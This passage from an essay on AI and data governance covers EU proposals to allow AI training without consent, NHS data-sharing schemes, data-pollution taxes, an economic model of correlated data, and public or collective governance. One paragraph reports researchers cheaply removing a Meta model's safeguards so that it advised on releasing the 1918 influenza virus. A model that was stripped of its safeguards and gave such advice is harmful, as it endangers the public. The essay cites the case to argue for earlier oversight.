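The privacy group noyb sees the same text as a "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, accused governments of agreeing to "take our data and feed it to AI companies for free". The group argues that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over a fundamental right, including for old chats and people who never used an AI product. It expects the largest American firms to gain most, since few European companies have as much data or capital. It also rejects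 the claim that the Council added real safeguards, because the articles the text mentions would apply anyway.

"Expropriation" implies ownership, and Bambauer would answer that the state cannot expropriate what nobody owned. But most of noyb's complaint doesn't depend on that word. Someone who wrote to a friend in 2012 could not have expected a company to train a model on the message, and she gets no say in this new use and no share of the profit.

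Noyb probably overstates the text's legal effect. If Cornelißen's account is right, a developer could still fail the test, for example by collecting far more data than it needed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned more cautiously that people could read the Commission's version as a presumption that large-scale reuse is lawful. That danger seems more realistic. A regulator could still find against a developer, but legislators would already have singled out AI training as a legitimate use.

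The right to object may also have become weaker since the Commission's proposal. Under an unconditional right, the company must stop when a person objects, even if she gives no reason. Under Article 21, she must usually give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. The Council would extend this conditional right to AI uses that rest on other legal grounds, but most training on people's posts would rest on legitimate interest, where they can already object.

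Some governments had other objections. Spain wanted companies to go on justifying any use of real personal data, and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought that a special rule for AI would break the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union body ETUCE, expresses concern that companies would train AI on the data of students and staff, who have little choice about which software their school uses.

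None of this is law yet. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a joint draft from two European Parliament committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards but left some issues open because the political groups disagreed. Members then proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero reports that one lead negotiator, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rules out compromises on data protection, while the other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants real deregulation and doubts that Europe will ever have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council.

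### Health records in England and the EU

Medical research offers better evidence that using data without consent can benefit society. In 2020 researchers used a system called OpenSAFELY to analyse the pseudonymised records of more than 17 million adults in England, without asking each person for consent, and identified who was most likely to die of Covid-19. *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson and colleagues, 2020) reported the results within months. The researchers ran their code where the records were already stored, so they did not need their own copy.

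England's earlier care.data scheme shows how such projects can fail. From 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) planned to copy records from family doctors into a central database and link them to hospital records for planning and research. A 2012 law allowed this without consent, although patients could opt out. In January 2014 the NHS sent leaflets to every household, but a BBC poll the next month found that fewer than a third of adults remembered getting one. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had sold hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, whose work helps insurers set prices. The NHS paused the scheme that February and abandoned it in July 2016. By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2% of the population, had opted out of having their data passed on.

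The government tried a similar plan in 2021 and gave patients about six weeks to opt out. More than a million opted out in one month, and ministers postponed the plan indefinitely. The total number of opt-outs passed three million, or about one patient in twenty.

The other nineteen did not necessarily trust the scheme. Judging by the leaflet poll, many had never heard of it, and others may not have got round to filling in a form. The timing of the opt-outs is more informative than the total. A settled dislike of sharing records would probably have produced a steady trickle, but in 2021 people left in a rush once campaigners and newspapers had publicised the deadline. That looks like distrust of this particular plan and the way the government had introduced it.

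The opt-outs were also too few to ruin most research. The schemes stopped because doctors, campaigners and eventually ministers lost confidence in them. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) argues that care.data had legal authority but lacked a social licence, meaning public acceptance that those in charge were using the records properly and for good ends.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law of 2025, will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health records without patients' consent, mostly from March 2029. The Commission's original proposal had no opt-out, but the final law lets patients opt out of this use at any time without giving a reason. Countries may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes. Nobody will know how many Europeans opt out until the system opens.

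### Less regulation or more

Both the Health Data Space and Article 88bis would let developers train AI without consent, but they put very different controls in its place.

| | European Health Data Space | Article 88bis, Council version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Listed purposes, such as health research, public health policy and training medical algorithms | Developing or operating any AI system |
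| Who decides beforehand | A public body, which issues a permit | The company, which does its own weighing |
| Access to data | In a secure environment, from which users can take only anonymous results | On the company's own systems, with safeguards |
| Refusal | Opt-out without reasons, which countries can override for some public purposes | Right to object, which the company can override on compelling grounds |

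Article 88bis does not require any benefit to society. A company could rely on it to build a cancer detector or a better advertising system, as long as each passed the test. Yet in the same negotiations, an undated paper from the Council of the EU suggested defining scientific research partly by its contribution to the public interest. The ministers justify the package by pointing to growth and lower costs, which may well benefit society, but nobody has to show that a particular model will do so.

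An argument against consent is therefore incomplete without a proposal for what should replace it. Bambauer offers one, and it would have the law forbid some uses of data. The Council's text resembles her safe harbours, but it adds few limits of its own and relies mostly on existing law. A study for the European Parliament found that the Commission's original changes tended to weaken data protection, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*.

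There is a political reason to expect this. Companies have a strong interest in removing a consent requirement that delays them, and much less interest in the permits and prohibitions that might replace it. If legislators drop the requirement first and promise to add those controls later, they give up some of the leverage they need to pass them.

The Health Data Space, by contrast, is in some respects stricter than a consent requirement. Nobody may use its data to set insurance premiums, decide whom to hire or target advertising, even if the patients would have agreed.

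## The case for treating AI harm like pollution

One good reason to keep health records from insurers, even when a patient is willing to share hers, is that sharing them can harm other patients. Suppose healthy people let an insurer read their records in return for cheaper cover. Both benefit, but the insurer can then guess that people who refuse are more likely to be ill, and charge them more.

This is an externality, and pollution is the standard example. A steelworks and its customers don't have to breathe the smoke, so they agree on a price that leaves out its harm to the neighbours. They therefore make and buy more steel than they would if the price covered that harm. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that taxes could correct this kind of problem. Better-informed consent could not correct it, since a customer may know all about the smoke and still have no reason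 to pay to prevent it.

The argument for treating AI harm like pollution applies even when everyone who consents is careful, well informed and free to refuse.

### Ben-Shahar's idea of data pollution

In *Data Pollution* (2018), the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar applied this reasoning to databases of personal information. He thinks privacy law concentrates on the people in the database and neglects harm to everyone else. In one of his examples, the fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised, and clusters of activity in remote places revealed secret American military sites. This damaged national security even if none of the users objected to being on the map.

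Ben-Shahar's most prominent example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on Facebook users before the 2016 US presidential election. He thinks the data may have helped spread political lies. If it did, the main harm was to the election, and the users may have been content with how they voted. Strava is the stronger example because nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed the election result.

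Ben-Shahar also offers an explanation of the "privacy paradox", in which people tell pollsters that they value their privacy but give their data away for very little. Perhaps they worry much more about what databases do to society than about what will happen to them personally, so they have no personal reason to hold back. This fits the facts, but so does the simpler explanation that people don't know what they are giving away.

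### Why contracts, lawsuits and disclosure fall short

If people dislike data pollution, companies might be expected to compete to offer less of it. Some have tried. Ben-Shahar reports that AT&T and Comcast sold broadband plans without data collection for roughly twice the normal price, and that the great majority of customers turned them down. (At that price, many would have refused for the money alone.)

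His better evidence is that contracts do protect data when a leak would hurt the customer herself. Adult websites and cloud storage services promise tighter security than most. He compares their customers to people buying kerosene heaters, who care about fumes inside their own homes.

Customers also rarely learn how well a company guards their data until something goes wrong, and expert ratings may not help. One grading service gave both Facebook and Strava an A. It compared each app's behaviour with what people expected of it, and Ben-Shahar suspects they expected very little.

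Lawsuits could in theory make companies pay for the harm they cause to strangers. But someone who suffers identity theft three years after a data breach can seldom prove which company leaked her details, since many may have held them. People who lived near factories had the same difficulty proving whose smoke made them ill. American courts have mostly refused to compensate people for added risk alone, much as the UK Supreme Court refused to compensate iPhone users for loss of control over their data. When the harm is to an election, no individual voter has a loss a court could measure.

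Disclosure laws require companies to publish privacy notices and warn people about breaches. Ben-Shahar expects little from these laws, because they only help if people use the information to get better terms or win lawsuits. He cites an estimate that reading every privacy notice an average person encounters in a year would take 76 days. Shorter notices would save time but give readers no new reason to protect strangers.

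Insurance weakens the incentive further. American law limits a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, and banks recover the rest through fees that careful and careless customers pay equally.

### Limits on collection, a data tax and liability for leaks

Ben-Shahar borrows three remedies from environmental law. The first is to limit the activity directly. Regulators require permits for factories and cap their emissions, and they could restrict what data a company collects and how long it keeps it. The GDPR already does some of this. A shop may record what its customers buy, for example, but has no good reason to collect their social contacts. For the most sensitive data, regulators could require a permit and make an impact assessment part of the application.

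He is wary of going much further, because regulators would have to predict which uses of data will do harm. Few people guessed that web searches could help detect epidemics. He also does not think that companies should trade permits, as American power stations did to reduce sulphur dioxide. If the danger comes from one company combining many kinds of data, a market in permits would make that easier.

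He prefers a tax on data collection. A shop that sells a kettle for cash collects no data and would pay nothing, but it would pay if it sold the kettle through its website, which records the buyer's browsing and payment details. The rate could rise with the size of the database and the sensitivity of the data. It could also depend on need, so that a hospital would pay less for health data than a gym, and a gym less than a social network. Companies would then have to consider whether each piece of data was worth collecting, which they now have little reason to do.

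Ben-Shahar would charge the tax to users. Who pays makes little economic difference, because prices adjust, but he wants people to see that their sharing affects others. Someone with 1,000 Facebook friends exposes more people than someone with 100, so she should pay more. He wants to protect everyone else from the bargain between user and company, while defenders of consent focus on protecting the user from the company. He would also reject Berg and Davidson's hope that people could earn money from their data, because he considers such payments "equivalent to paying people to pollute".

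The remaining remedy deals with leaks. Hirsch (2014), in *The Glass House Effect*, had already compared big data to "a massive oil tanker" exposed to hackers, criminals and human error, and looked to oil pollution law for ways to protect privacy. His comparison is mostly about injuries to privacy, while Ben-Shahar also counts the harm that leaks do to the wider public. Workers can remove some of the oil from a beach after a spill, but nobody can gather up copied data, so Ben-Shahar relies on deterrence. A company would pay the state a fixed sum for each record it leaked, without any victim having to prove an injury.

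Ben-Shahar would set the fine by multiplying the average loss from identity theft, about $1,500, by the chance that a leak causes it. He puts that chance at perhaps 14% to 30% when the leak includes a person's social security number, which gives $210 to $450 per person. This is probably too high. In 2017 hackers stole the financial records of 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax, so the fine would have been between $30 billion and $64 billion, more than the $16.8 billion he gives for all American identity fraud in a year. Many people in the breach would have suffered identity theft anyway, and a fair charge would cover only the added risk.

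Even a much smaller charge might exceed what companies pay now. Equifax settled with American authorities in 2019 for at least $575 million, or about $4 a person. Ben-Shahar would also make companies insure themselves against such fines. Insurers would then have a reason to test their customers' security and charge careless ones more.

### Privacy as a public good

Clean air is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who do nothing to keep it clean, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. In *Privacy as a Public Good*, Fairfield and Engel (2015) argue that privacy is partly a public good too. A person who keeps her contacts list to herself protects everyone on it, but she bears the inconvenience alone.

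Fairfield and Engel are more hopeful than Ben-Shahar about what people can do without heavy-handed government intervention. In a typical public-goods experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. People contribute substantial amounts, even though a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Communication, the way experimenters describe the task, and the power to punish free riders can all increase contributions. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities could use similar methods to protect privacy.

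The difficulty is that these experiments usually involve small groups, while a social network may have a billion users who mostly don't know each other. The company that profits from their data also decides how they can communicate. In *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) called for more analysis of such platforms and asked what kind of government intervention might be necessary.

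### How two people can agree and both lose

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models what happens to the price of data when one person's data reveals something about another. In the model, a platform wants to predict a fact about each user, called her type, *X*, such as her risk of a disease. Her data is a noisy measurement of her type, *S* = *X* + *Z*, where *Z* is random error.

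The information leaked about a user, *I*, is the amount by which the platform's data reduces the average squared error of its best guess about her. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1, and the user values her lost privacy at *v* per unit. If she sells her data for a price *p*, her payoff is *p* − *vI*. If she refuses, she gets no payment and still loses *vI*, but *I* is smaller because it includes only what other people's data reveals about her.

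The platform's payments to users cancel out, so the total surplus is the sum of (1 − *v*)*I* over all users. A leak increases this surplus if the platform values the information more than the user values her privacy, and reduces it if she values her privacy more.

Take identical twins, Ana and Beth, whose disease risks have a correlation of 0.9. Each risk has a variance of 1, and so does the error in each twin's data. Both twins value privacy at 1.5 per unit. The information leaked about Ana depends on who shares:

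| Who shares | Information leaked about Ana | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | |
| Only Ana | 0.500 | 1² / (1 + 1) |
| Only Beth | 0.405 | 0.9² / (1 + 1) |
| Both | 0.627 | 0.405 + (1 − 0.405)² / (2 − 0.405) |

If Beth shares, Ana can no longer keep most of her information private. Refusing to share would reduce Ana's leak only from 0.627 to 0.405, and she values that reduction of 0.222 units at 1.5 × 0.222 = 0.333. The platform can therefore buy her data for 0.333, although she values all the privacy she loses at 0.940. The same is true of Beth if Ana shares.

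| | Payments | Value of information gained or privacy lost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Beth together | +0.666 | −1.881 | −1.215 |
| The platform | −0.666 | +1.254 | +0.588 |
| Total | 0 | −0.627 | −0.627 |

All three agreed, yet together they are worse off. Each twin's net loss is 1.5 × 0.405, or about 0.608, which equals the harm from her sister's sharing. The platform pays each twin for the privacy she chooses to give up, but nobody pays for what she reveals about her sister.

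If the twins' risks were unrelated, the platform would have to pay each twin 0.75 for a record worth only 0.5 to it, so it would buy nothing. Because their risks are so similar, it can buy both records for 0.666, less than the 0.75 it would pay for one record alone.

At a price of 0.333, there is also an equilibrium in which neither twin shares. If Ana expects Beth to refuse, she would lose privacy worth 0.75 by sharing, so she refuses too. Acemoglu and colleagues address this by defining equilibrium from the platform's side. The platform sets the prices first, and if the users could respond in more than one stable way, the response that is best for the platform counts as the equilibrium.

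The bad result here doesn't depend on this assumption. The platform could offer Ana slightly more than 0.75, enough for her to share regardless of what Beth does. Beth would then accept slightly more than 0.333. The platform would still make a profit of about 0.171, and the total loss would still be 0.627. The twins could easily avoid this loss by agreeing to refuse together, but millions of strangers would find such an agreement hard to reach.

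The result depends on how much people value privacy. If the twins valued it at less than 1 per unit, the sale would increase the total surplus, although the platform would take the gains. If they valued it at more than about 2.82, the platform would find their data too expensive. Harmful sales happen between these values, and nobody knows how many real users are in that range. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the data of people who value their privacy at more than 1 are uncorrelated with everyone else's.

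The model undermines a common argument that people must care little about privacy because they sell their data so cheaply, though it does not prove that data markets do more harm than good. Ana sells cheaply because Beth has already revealed most of what the platform wants to know about Ana. In a real market, the strength of this effect depends on how well AI systems can infer facts about people who withhold their data.

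In the model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would produce the best outcome, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider this impractical. A uniform tax on data sales helps only under some conditions. The paper also proposes a mediator that would remove whatever each user's data reveals about other people, unlike ordinary anonymisation, which hides the person who shares the data.

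### From taxing data to taxing AI

AI can also harm outsiders without using data about them, as satellite navigation does when it sends traffic down a residential street. A data tax would miss much of this harm. Faivre and Cen (2026) consider taxes on AI itself in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* and give three reasons for them: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for regulation.

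American politicians have started to propose such taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while other AI laws often need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

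Data centres are the clearest example for those who would treat AI harm like pollution. In Ohio, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. But when more customers want electricity, buyers pay more and sellers earn more, as in any market, so a higher price isn't by itself the kind of externality that pollution taxes correct.

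The comparison with pollution works better when a utility expands the grid for a data centre that then uses less power than expected, and residents pay for the unused capacity. To address this, Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

Illustrators who lose work to image generators raise a similar question. Losing customers to a cheaper competitor is not normally an externality that calls for a corrective tax. The illustrators have a stronger complaint if the competitor trained its model on their pictures without asking or paying them, but that complaint is about fairness or ownership. Faivre and Cen's second reason, sharing gains and costs, fits this case better than a comparison with pollution.

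Their third reason is that a tax could help fund AI regulators, which are short of money and expertise in Britain and elsewhere. But a regulator funded by a tax on AI has some interest in the industry's growth.

Any such tax needs a base that officials can measure. Utilities already record electricity use, and taxing it would encourage companies to make their models more efficient. A tax on reserved capacity would instead encourage them to keep their demand steady. Either way, officials would have to separate AI from other computing in the same building, and companies might move to places with lower taxes. Electricity use is also a poor guide to most other harms, since a nudification app, for example, may use very little.

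### Benefits to people outside the deal

Data can help outsiders as well as harm them, whereas smoke rarely helps anyone. OpenSAFELY's findings about Covid-19, for example, could help people far beyond England. If such benefits are common, people may share too little data, and a tax would make the problem worse. Many economists have argued that markets produce too little data sharing for roughly this reason.

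Ben-Shahar replies that companies have good reason to find the benefits of data and sell them, while nobody profits from finding the harms, so the benefits will largely be realized without government help. This is plausible for a navigation app, whose maker can charge users or advertisers, but much less so for OpenSAFELY, whose researchers published their results for anyone to use. Ben-Shahar concedes that some benefits are too widely spread for companies to capture, and that a subsidy may sometimes be the right policy.

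In the twins' case, a benefit to other patients worth more than 0.627 would turn the total loss into a gain. Ana and Beth would still lose 1.215 between them, so somebody would have to decide whether to compensate them. A sensible data tax would at least exempt or subsidise public research, and fall mainly on uses whose benefits go to the company.

### Harms to democracy have no obvious price

A pollution tax should equal the harm, but no one can put a reliable price on a distorted election. Ben-Shahar admits this and notes that even the disputed estimates of damage from carbon emissions rest on far better measurements than anyone has for the harm from data. He proposes starting with a small tax. Companies know roughly what data is worth to them, so even a nominal charge would stop them from hoarding data they hardly need, and officials could raise it for practices that look dangerous.

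That would reduce careless collection and perhaps the size of leaks. It would do little to stop a campaign that expects to win an election with the data, because the campaign would pay the tax. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a reason to prefer a cap in such cases. A cap is safer than a tax when a regulator doesn't know how companies will respond to the tax and harm rises steeply once an activity passes a certain level.

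Companies shouldn't be allowed to cause some harms, even if they pay for them. Ben-Shahar himself distinguishes privacy violations, which he says have to stop, from pollution, which he says only needs a price. Yet his examples of data pollution include advertisements suggesting that a person had an arrest record, which appeared more often beside searches for names that sounded Black. A company that paid a tax on each of these advertisements would still be discriminating. Faivre and Cen accept that taxes may be poorly suited to privacy loss and discrimination.

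Environmental law bans some substances outright instead of pricing them. Ben-Shahar doubts that data has an equivalent, since almost any data has good uses. AI systems can be more specialised than data, and the EU has already banned systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

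## The case for governing AI through public institutions

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) accepts that economists can call data's effects on outsiders externalities, but she thinks the comparison with pollution wrongly makes them sound accidental. A factory owner would get rid of the smoke if it cost nothing to do so, but a company often trains a model on some people's data in order to predict or influence others.

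If she is right, a tax on data would lead companies to collect less but would leave open the main question of which predictions about people a society should allow. Supporters of public governance want legislatures and public bodies to decide this, because the predictions affect whole groups of people whose interests conflict.

### Vertical and horizontal relations

Viljoen, a legal scholar, calls the relation between a person and the company that collects her data "vertical". Privacy notices, contracts and most data protection rights deal with this relation. "Horizontal" relations connect people whose data shows something they have in common, such as a gene, a street or a pattern of movement. These people may never meet, but a company can apply what it learns from some of them to the rest.

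Viljoen's main example builds on a real project. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and research groups access to images of prisoners' tattoos to develop software that identifies people and gang members. In her example, police photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, and a company uses the picture to build software that recognises gang tattoos. Officers later detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. In this version, giving Adam a stronger right to control his picture would also help Ben, because Adam would probably refuse to let the company have it, and then nobody could use it against Ben.

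Now suppose Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts the picture on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and builds its software from the pictures there. Adam agrees with all of this, including the purpose, so even a perfect consent form would not stop officers from detaining Ben.

Ben could have rights over his own data, but the company built the software without using any of it. Giving Ben a veto over Adam's picture would not help him much either, because the software would work about as well without any single picture. Ben's interest is in whether anyone may build such software at all, and everybody with the same tattoo shares that interest. Viljoen, in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, adds that people cannot consent for others, although in effect they do this all the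 time in the digital economy.

This is a better argument against consent and data ownership than against individual rights in general. Ben could have a right not to be detained merely because a program matched his tattoo, and that right would protect him wherever the pictures came from. But it would not settle whether the police may use the program to choose whom to watch, and Ben might never notice if they did.

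Horizontal relations can also make existing inequality worse. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs an Amazon Ring doorbell camera and joins its neighbourhood app, which works with the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, never agreed to this. Both may be a little safer from burglars, but Cara is at greater risk of violence from police or neighbours responding to an alert. Viljoen considers this a different kind of wrong from an unpriced cost because it reinforces a racial hierarchy, which giving Cara a share of Amazon's profits would not correct.

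### When a public body may collect data without consent

Viljoen also tries to explain why some compulsory data collection is legitimate. She compares two imaginary organisations that record every time a household in a dry region uses water. Watercorp, a company, might use the records to raise prices at busy times, steer customers towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell information about customers' habits to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority, wants to plan for droughts and share water fairly in a region where the poorest districts face the greatest risk of shortages.

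Cate objects to Waterorg's plan because it will probably limit how much water she can use. Withholding her own records would do her little good, since the authority could learn the same things from similar households nearby. But if many residents withheld theirs, the authority might plan badly, and people in the poorest districts would suffer most.

Watercorp could pass a consent test with a good enough consent form, while Waterorg would fail if it collected data from Cate against her will. Viljoen thinks Waterorg has the better claim. Residents can influence its aims through democratic politics, and constitutional limits restrict what it may do to individuals. They have no comparable say over Watercorp, even if they can leave or demand payment.

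The example makes public ownership look more important than it is. A public authority could sell its records too, and a regulator could forbid a private water company to do so. Viljoen's argument depends more on whether the people affected can shape the purposes and conditions of the collection.

### Why people rarely go to court

Even people with good legal claims may never bring them. Smuha identifies three problems with relying on individuals to enforce the law against AI systems.

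She calls the first the knowledge gap: people often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove it. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined official records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model secret, and officials had no general duty to tell people that their records had been used. A court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020, ruling that it violated the right to private life, but it took a coalition of campaign groups to bring the case.

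In other cases a person knows about the harm, but it is too small to justify a lawsuit. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. A false facial recognition match might lead a police officer to stop an innocent man for ten minutes. Suing would be a far greater burden than the stop, so he is unlikely to do it, even if such errors fall mostly on one racial group.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, in which members of the public collectively report problems with AI systems already in use. Reports of ten-minute stops could then reveal a pattern, though somebody would still need the power to act on it.

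Smuha's "egocentrism problem" arises when someone gives up her own protection for a personal benefit and makes it harder for others to act. According to Viljoen, Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from about 270,000 people who downloaded an app, and through them obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users. Some of those who downloaded the app may have been happy with the bargain, and their agreement would weaken a campaign group's attempt to sue on their behalf. "Egocentrism" is a slightly unfair name, since few of the 270,000 can have known what would happen to their friends' data.

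A person who overcame all these problems might still not know whom to sue. Smuha points out that one system may combine components from several developers, many employees may share responsibility for using it, and many organisations may run similar systems. Perhaps no single developer, employee or organisation caused the harm.

### Lawful systems that nobody oversees as a whole

Public regulators can act where individuals do not. In the Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), however, trade policy adviser Heidi Lund argues that regulators' powers in the EU mostly concern illegal content, technical faults and harm to identifiable people. She says the rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful systems on what people know, how they judge information and what they do.

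Suppose a teenager pauses over a weight-loss video. The recommender system treats the pause as interest and shows her more videos about extreme dieting and fewer from doctors or people who have recovered from eating disorders. Each video may be legal. Product safety law can cover damage to mental health, but only if the damage is fairly immediate and somebody can trace it to the product. The AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation and sets duties for listed high-risk uses, but these rules leave out most recommender systems.

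Lund attributes the gap partly to how the EU divides responsibility. Market surveillance authorities oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, but no authority has a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society.

Lund calls this a "blind spot", which is somewhat too strong. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. She objects that the law does not say how much cumulative damage should trigger action. Even so, the European Commission has used it against a design feature, TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos. After the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme from the EU.

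The size of the problem is also uncertain. Lund acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much harm filter bubbles do, and that little evidence connects such effects to trade.

### Design rules instead of consent procedures

Hartzog (2024), in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, thinks that requiring clearer notices and better consent forms would fail. He cites a Consumer Reports study which found that, in some cases, nearly 48,000 companies had sent Facebook data about a single user. Nobody could make a considered decision about each company.

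But his more original argument is that people get used to surveillance. When companies introduce something like facial recognition in airports, people find it creepy and critics protest, but the companies carry on and most people stop minding. This is a serious problem for laws that base limits on surveillance on what people expect, because those expectations change with each new product. It also makes consent less informative, since people may agree only because they have given up objecting.

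Hartzog also does not expect responsible companies to solve the problem. Google held back from adding facial recognition to its services because it feared the technology was dangerous, but Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead with their own facial recognition services.

He wants lawmakers to impose duties on companies, regulate the design of their products, set protective defaults and create what he calls "data dead ends". For example, early doorbell cameras simply showed the owner the area in front of her door, but some newer ones include facial recognition. Under a consent rule, Alice could turn this on, and Cara would have to find out and object. A design rule could forbid manufacturers to include it, which would protect Cara even if she never noticed the camera.

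Such a rule would also stop some harmless uses. A blind woman might want her doorbell to tell her which friend has arrived, and her friends might be glad to agree. Lawmakers could write an exception for her, but each exception gives manufacturers a reason to keep building the feature.

### The powers that public bodies would need

Smuha wants public bodies to set standards for AI systems that could harm society, and to check that developers and users meet them. Borrowing from environmental law, she would require an impact assessment before such a system goes ahead. A council that wanted software to help decide welfare claims would have to publish its assessment and let residents comment before buying it. A public agency would monitor the wider effects of AI. Anyone could challenge a public decision that broke these rules, without proving that it harmed them personally.

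Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that oversight should start earlier, while companies are still developing the technology. They describe an experiment with a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train and refused to help a user who wanted to release the 1918 influenza virus. After researchers spent about $200 removing its safeguards, the model gave advice. Arbel and colleagues note that obtaining a recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Still, rules about how people may use the model would do little to stop someone already planning mass murder.

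Lund asks for less and proposes no new legislation. She wants regulators to have better access to companies' data, more capacity to assess risks and strong enough sanctions. She also wants them to treat design that maximises users' attention as a central risk under the Digital Services Act.

Viljoen goes furthest, because she wants public bodies to hold and use data as well as regulate it. For example, a law could require companies to give national statistics offices access to their datasets, with safeguards. She also discusses a proposal by Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, to let technology companies control their data for a limited number of years, much as drug companies hold patents. A public trust or independent agency would then manage the data for the public good. noyb's complaint about AI training would also apply to that trust or agency unless it held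 only anonymous data.

Viljoen hopes that public control would also change what data exists. Companies know a great deal about what people buy, but the public knows little about companies' supply chains or which employers have a history of discrimination.

### Whether companies would capture the regulators

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want. A company with billions at stake can send lawyers to every consultation, while most citizens have little reason to read the documents. AI regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge. Arbel and colleagues observe that market players, computer scientists and technologists have largely dominated American discussions of how to regulate AI. Ireland also has a conflict of interest, because it helps enforce the AI Act against American technology companies that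 provide much of its tax revenue.

Supporters of public governance can reply that companies have even more influence over consent than over regulators, because they write the notices and design the buttons. A regulator usually has to give reasons, and courts can review its decisions. Smuha's proposals would make capture harder by letting outsiders see the assessments and go to court. Clear prohibitions should help too, because officials cannot quietly weaken them the way they can a test they apply case by case.

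Yet a captured regulator can do more damage than a misleading consent form, because it can approve a harmful practice for everyone at once. That risk is a good reason to keep some individual rights that no regulator can set aside.

### Who decides what the public interest is

Officials can describe almost any policy as in the public interest. Smuha accepts that interests such as the rule of law are harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks regulators can break them down into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. For welfare software, regulators might track how often officials overrule its recommendations, whether claimants receive reasons and how many appeals succeed.

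These figures could show that a system was making decisions less accountable, but someone would still have to decide how much accountability to give up for faster payments. Viljoen would leave such choices to democratic institutions, guided by the ideal that people should relate to one another as equals.

Democratic procedure and equality can conflict, however. The US immigration agency bought phone location data to find and arrest people it suspected of being undocumented immigrants. Viljoen regards this as oppressive, but a majority of voters might support it, and undocumented immigrants cannot vote in federal elections. Someone would then have to enforce equality against the majority, probably a court relying on the kind of individual rights that Viljoen considers important but incomplete.

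### Whether public control would make the state too powerful

Viljoen wants the state to have more control over data, even though police and immigration officials do much of the harm in her examples. Leaving data with companies has not kept it from the state. The immigration agency bought location data that came from ordinary apps, including games and weather apps, and Ring's neighbourhood app had partnerships with more than 1,300 American law-enforcement agencies. Hartzog notes that governments are among the main buyers of AI and have similar incentives to extract data. A government that wants these tools has little reason to restrain the companies that sell them.

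Viljoen would keep some individual rights against the state. Public bodies that study whole populations could not use the results to single people out, and people would keep rights over biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls for public registers of the AI that governments use, open procurement, disclosure of decisions made with AI, and accessible ways to seek redress.

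Legal limits can fail in an emergency, though. Viljoen suggests building on institutions such as the US Census Bureau, which must keep its data confidential and use it only for narrow purposes. But Congress suspended the confidentiality rules during the Second World War, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. Governments cannot misuse records that nobody has collected, so even a trusted public body should have to show that it needs records before collecting them.

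Government power over what people see carries dangers too. Lund observes that China can intervene quickly against lawful content that it considers socially harmful, but does so without due process or respect for individual freedoms. One distortion she fears in Europe is a feed that mostly shows claims that EU digital regulation suppresses innovation. She objects to the one-sidedness, not the criticism. Even so, officials with the power to correct such a feed would be judging coverage of their own work. A ban on rewarding people for watching more videos is safer, because it applies regardless of the videos' content.

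## The case for consent given by groups

The law could let the people affected make these decisions together instead of leaving them to officials. The twins Ana and Beth, for example, would have avoided their loss if the platform had needed their joint permission, because they valued their privacy more than the platform valued their data. Supporters of collective consent want larger groups, such as a town's residents or a platform's users, to have the same power.

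### What the group gains and its members lose

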